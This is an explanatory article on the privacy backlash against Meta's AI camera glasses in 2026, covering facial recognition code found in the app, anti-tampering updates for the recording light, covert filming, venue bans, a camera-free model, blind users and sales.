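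In June, WIRED found code for a facial recognition system called NameTag in the companion app. The code could turn a face filmed by the glasses into a biometric signature, a set of measurements that software can compare with those of other faces. It also stored on the phone any faces it didn't recognise. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code had been in the app since January.

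Meta had never released NameTag as a feature. Constantin writes that the software was on 50 million phones, but that is the number of copies of the app, not the number of people whose faces it had scanned. There is no public evidence that the code identified anyone for an ordinary wearer.

Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report and denied that the two were related, which is hard to believe because the code had been in the app for about five months. Meta had previously said it had made no final decision about facial recognition. That could be accurate, because companies often build things they never launch. Constantin also quotes Meta as saying that the system "does not exist", which is true only if Meta meant a feature that customers could use.

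Meta could still restore the removed code in a later update. In September the company said it was refraining from facial recognition for now. That month two families filed a proposed class action alleging that Meta had taken biometric data from Instagram and Facebook pictures to build a recognition system for the glasses.

### What Meta did about the capture light

The glasses already disabled the camera when something covered the light, but some owners had damaged or disconnected the light, and sellers offered to do this for them, some advertising on Meta's platforms. In July, Meta announced an update that switches off the camera if the glasses detect such tampering. Engadget describes the update as mandatory for all of Meta's smart glasses, while *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentions only the second generation. If only the second generation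 gets the update, older pairs could still record after their lights have been damaged or disconnected.

Meta also began removing Facebook Marketplace listings that offered to disable the light, and threatened the sellers with legal action. It rejected a shutter sound, arguing that one loud enough for people nearby to hear would be impractical. Phones sold in Japan and South Korea commonly make such a sound, but the glasses' speakers sit next to the wearer's ears.

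*Meta släcker kameran på tusentals "pervo-glasögon"* (Colliander, 2026), citing Semafor, reports that Meta had disabled the cameras on thousands of users' glasses by the start of September. The glasses still work as headphones. Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables business, said that less than a tenth of a percent of all glasses sold appeared to have been tampered with. He called the effort to stop tampering a never-ending game of cat and mouse.

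Himel's figure is reassuring about tampering but not about covert filming, because a wearer can leave the light intact and still film people who don't notice it. CJR describes a test in which the YouTuber Ryan Osmond found that people mostly couldn't tell whether his glasses were recording. Meta has started a campaign on billboards and social media to teach the public what the light looks like. That may help, but strangers still have to watch for it. Ines Legendre, a lawyer at the French child-protection group e-Enfance, told Reuters that seeing a light come on doesn't mean a person agrees to be filmed.

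Instagram's rules could reach men who film without disabling the glasses' recording light. In July its head, Adam Mosseri, promised to remove videos that harass people, and Meta took down some accounts. Almost a month later, a 404 Media reporter still easily found pages of Reels in which men approached women who seemed unaware of the camera or who told the men to stop. Consistent removal might achieve more than another change to the light, because fewer men will have a reason to make these videos if they attract fewer viewers.

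Meta was also testing a prototype that could make the problem worse. The Financial Times reported in July that the "super-sensing" glasses would collect sound continuously and take a picture every few seconds, so that wearers could later ask about what they had seen or heard. Executives had discussed leaving the light off during this. Neither Meta nor the wearer would keep the raw recordings, and the plans could still change. Mark McCreary, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, told Fortune that the anti-tampering update was a positive move but seemed at odds with the prototype.

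### Glasses without a camera

A model with no camera would settle both complaints about pictures. In mid-September, The Information reported that Meta was preparing one under the working name Luna, with six microphones for talking to the assistant. Colliander (2026) writes in *"Pervoglasögon" utan kamera kan bli svar på kritiken* that deliveries could start in October. Meta unveiled camera-free Ray-Bans at its Connect event later in September, priced at S$450 in Singapore, according to a Straits Times headline linked from The Economist's article. It is less clear when they reached customers.

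The microphones leave part of the Nairobi problem unsolved, because reviewers could still hear some recordings. But hearing part of a stranger's conversation is usually less intrusive than watching a stranger undress.

Futurism called the model a litmus test. If it sells well, many customers presumably wanted an assistant and headphones more than a camera. Poor sales would be harder to interpret, because buyers might dislike the price or the frames.

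### Owners leave them at home

Some owners have stopped wearing their glasses in public. Engadget interviewed five people who had been enthusiastic about them, and only Danielle, a travel host in Florida, cited the annotators. She read that contractors were seeing intimate images, then read about men harassing women. She compares her glasses to "a fancy paper weight" and hasn't worn them since.

Christian Eisenbarth, a videographer in Los Angeles, uses his Meta glasses only at home because he is afraid of looking like a creep. Martino Wong, an early buyer, sometimes folds his up and hangs them on his shirt in crowded places. Will Kujawa was considering a pair with prescription lenses for filming behind the scenes at work, but he had second thoughts after seeing comments that called wearers predators. If he buys them, he plans to carry ordinary glasses as well. Jeremy, a photographer, still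 wears his but has turned off cloud uploads and chosen the strictest privacy settings he could find.

Five people can't represent millions of owners, and Engadget chose people who could talk about the backlash. None of the five had met with hostility in person, but other wearers have. Influencers told Fast Company Middle East that they get withering looks when they film in public. At an open-air performance of *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, the parent of a young actor accused The Economist's correspondent of filming. He had lost his charging case and was wearing the dead glasses as sunglasses.

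Venues and employers have begun to restrict the glasses too:

- Monopoly Events, which runs Comic-Con events in Britain, banned them in July after visitors and celebrity guests raised concerns about covert recording.
- Some British cinemas have banned them, according to 商傳媒's *智慧眼鏡偷拍惹議 法國檢察官啟動刑事調查* (2026), a Taiwanese report. It adds that Australia was considering a ban in government workplaces.
- Several nightclubs and workplaces have introduced complete bans, Colliander reports.
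- Norway's government was considering a ban on smart glasses and other wearable cameras in September. The country's consumer council and data protection authority had already called for a stop to sales.

A venue can enforce such a rule only if staff recognise the glasses, which look much like ordinary Ray-Bans. It also has to decide what to do about customers who need the lenses to see or rely on the assistant to describe what is in front of them.

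### Blind users and ordinary owners

For people who can't see well enough to read a menu, the camera is the reason to buy the glasses, because the assistant can read it aloud while they keep both hands free for a cane or a guide dog. Meta is donating 130,000 pairs to blind American veterans, and Himel wants US health authorities to recognise the glasses as an assistive device, which could lead Medicare and Medicaid to pay for them. Meta's *Announcing the AI Glasses Impact Grant Recipients* (2026) lists 30 American organisations that received grants to use the glasses for work, learning and independent living.

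The glasses help blind people, though Meta also benefits commercially. Keri Gray, a disability activist who used to advise Meta's Reality Labs division, sees more blind people using them. She also wants regulation because she thinks some places and moments should stay off limits.

Blind wearers may also be more exposed to the problem the annotators described. They can't easily check what else is in view before they ask a question, and they may need the assistant in a bathroom or while getting dressed. A camera-free model wouldn't help them, but the setting that blocks human review would if they can find it and use it with a screen reader. Facial recognition is a harder issue because disability advocates often ask for it. It would be useful for telling a blind person which friend had walked into the room, but it could also identify strangers.

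Sighted owners also have good reasons to like the glasses. Eisenbarth can film from his own point of view without strapping a camera to his chest, and others use the glasses for translation or to record their children while playing with them. Many resent the name "pervert glasses" because it treats them as suspects. Some Bluesky posts call for people to punch wearers in the face. Wiseman (2026), in *Bring Back Shame*, wants more scorn for wearers, though she jokes that she feels sorry for the "50 or so" who are neither perverts nor creeps.

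The name "pervert glasses" is unfair to most owners. Millions of people have bought the glasses, and nothing suggests that more than a small minority use them to harass anyone. But a woman on the street can't tell whether a wearer is part of that minority, and being wary is much less harmful to her than having her coworkers see a video of her.

Meta has argued that its glasses are no different from any other camera. 404 Media's *What's the Difference Between AI Glasses and an iPhone?* rejects the comparison, and Klosowski says the main difference is that people usually have to hold up a phone to film. A determined person can film secretly with a phone too, but doing it at eye level during a conversation takes much more effort. Shame might discourage some wearers, but it will hardly deter men who already post their harassment on their own accounts. Egliston, one of the Sydney researchers,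 was surprised by how firmly the name had stuck, but he points out that public sentiment "is not a governance mechanism".

### Sales in 2026 and the memory of Google Glass

People kept buying the glasses through the first months of the backlash. Worldwide shipments of smart glasses without a display rose 167% in the first quarter of 2026, to about 2.25 million. Sataua gives Meta's share as 69.2%, which would be roughly 1.6 million pairs. Only the last month of that quarter came after the Swedish report, but EssilorLuxottica's sales of AI glasses nearly doubled over the first half of the year. Hammond (2026) described the contrast in August in *The Internet Is Furious Over Meta’s AI Glasses but Sales Are Booming*.

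Growth then slowed sharply in the third quarter, when criticism was most intense. The backlash may have contributed, but so may cheaper frames, new competitors and the comparison with a strong quarter a year earlier. Sales figures also include glasses that buyers no longer wear, such as Danielle's. Figures on how often people use the camera would show the effect of the backlash much better, but Meta hasn't published them.

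Google Glass met a similar reaction a decade earlier. Google began selling it to developers for $1,500 in 2013 and discontinued that version less than two years later. Critics called the wearers "glassholes", and someone assaulted a journalist in San Francisco for wearing a pair, as Doczi recalls in an article for the group Electronic Frontiers Australia. In an early article on the backlash against Meta, Gizmodo warned of a second "glasshole" era and blamed the footage that contractors had seen.

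Ridicule may not be why Google Glass failed. The device was also expensive, looked strange and offered most people little they needed. Meta's cheapest new frames cost $299 and pass for ordinary glasses, which helps sales but also makes covert filming easier. Anyone could spot a person wearing Google Glass and avoid them. With Meta's glasses, a stranger may have to look for a small light, and The Economist's correspondent couldn't easily prove that his camera was dead.
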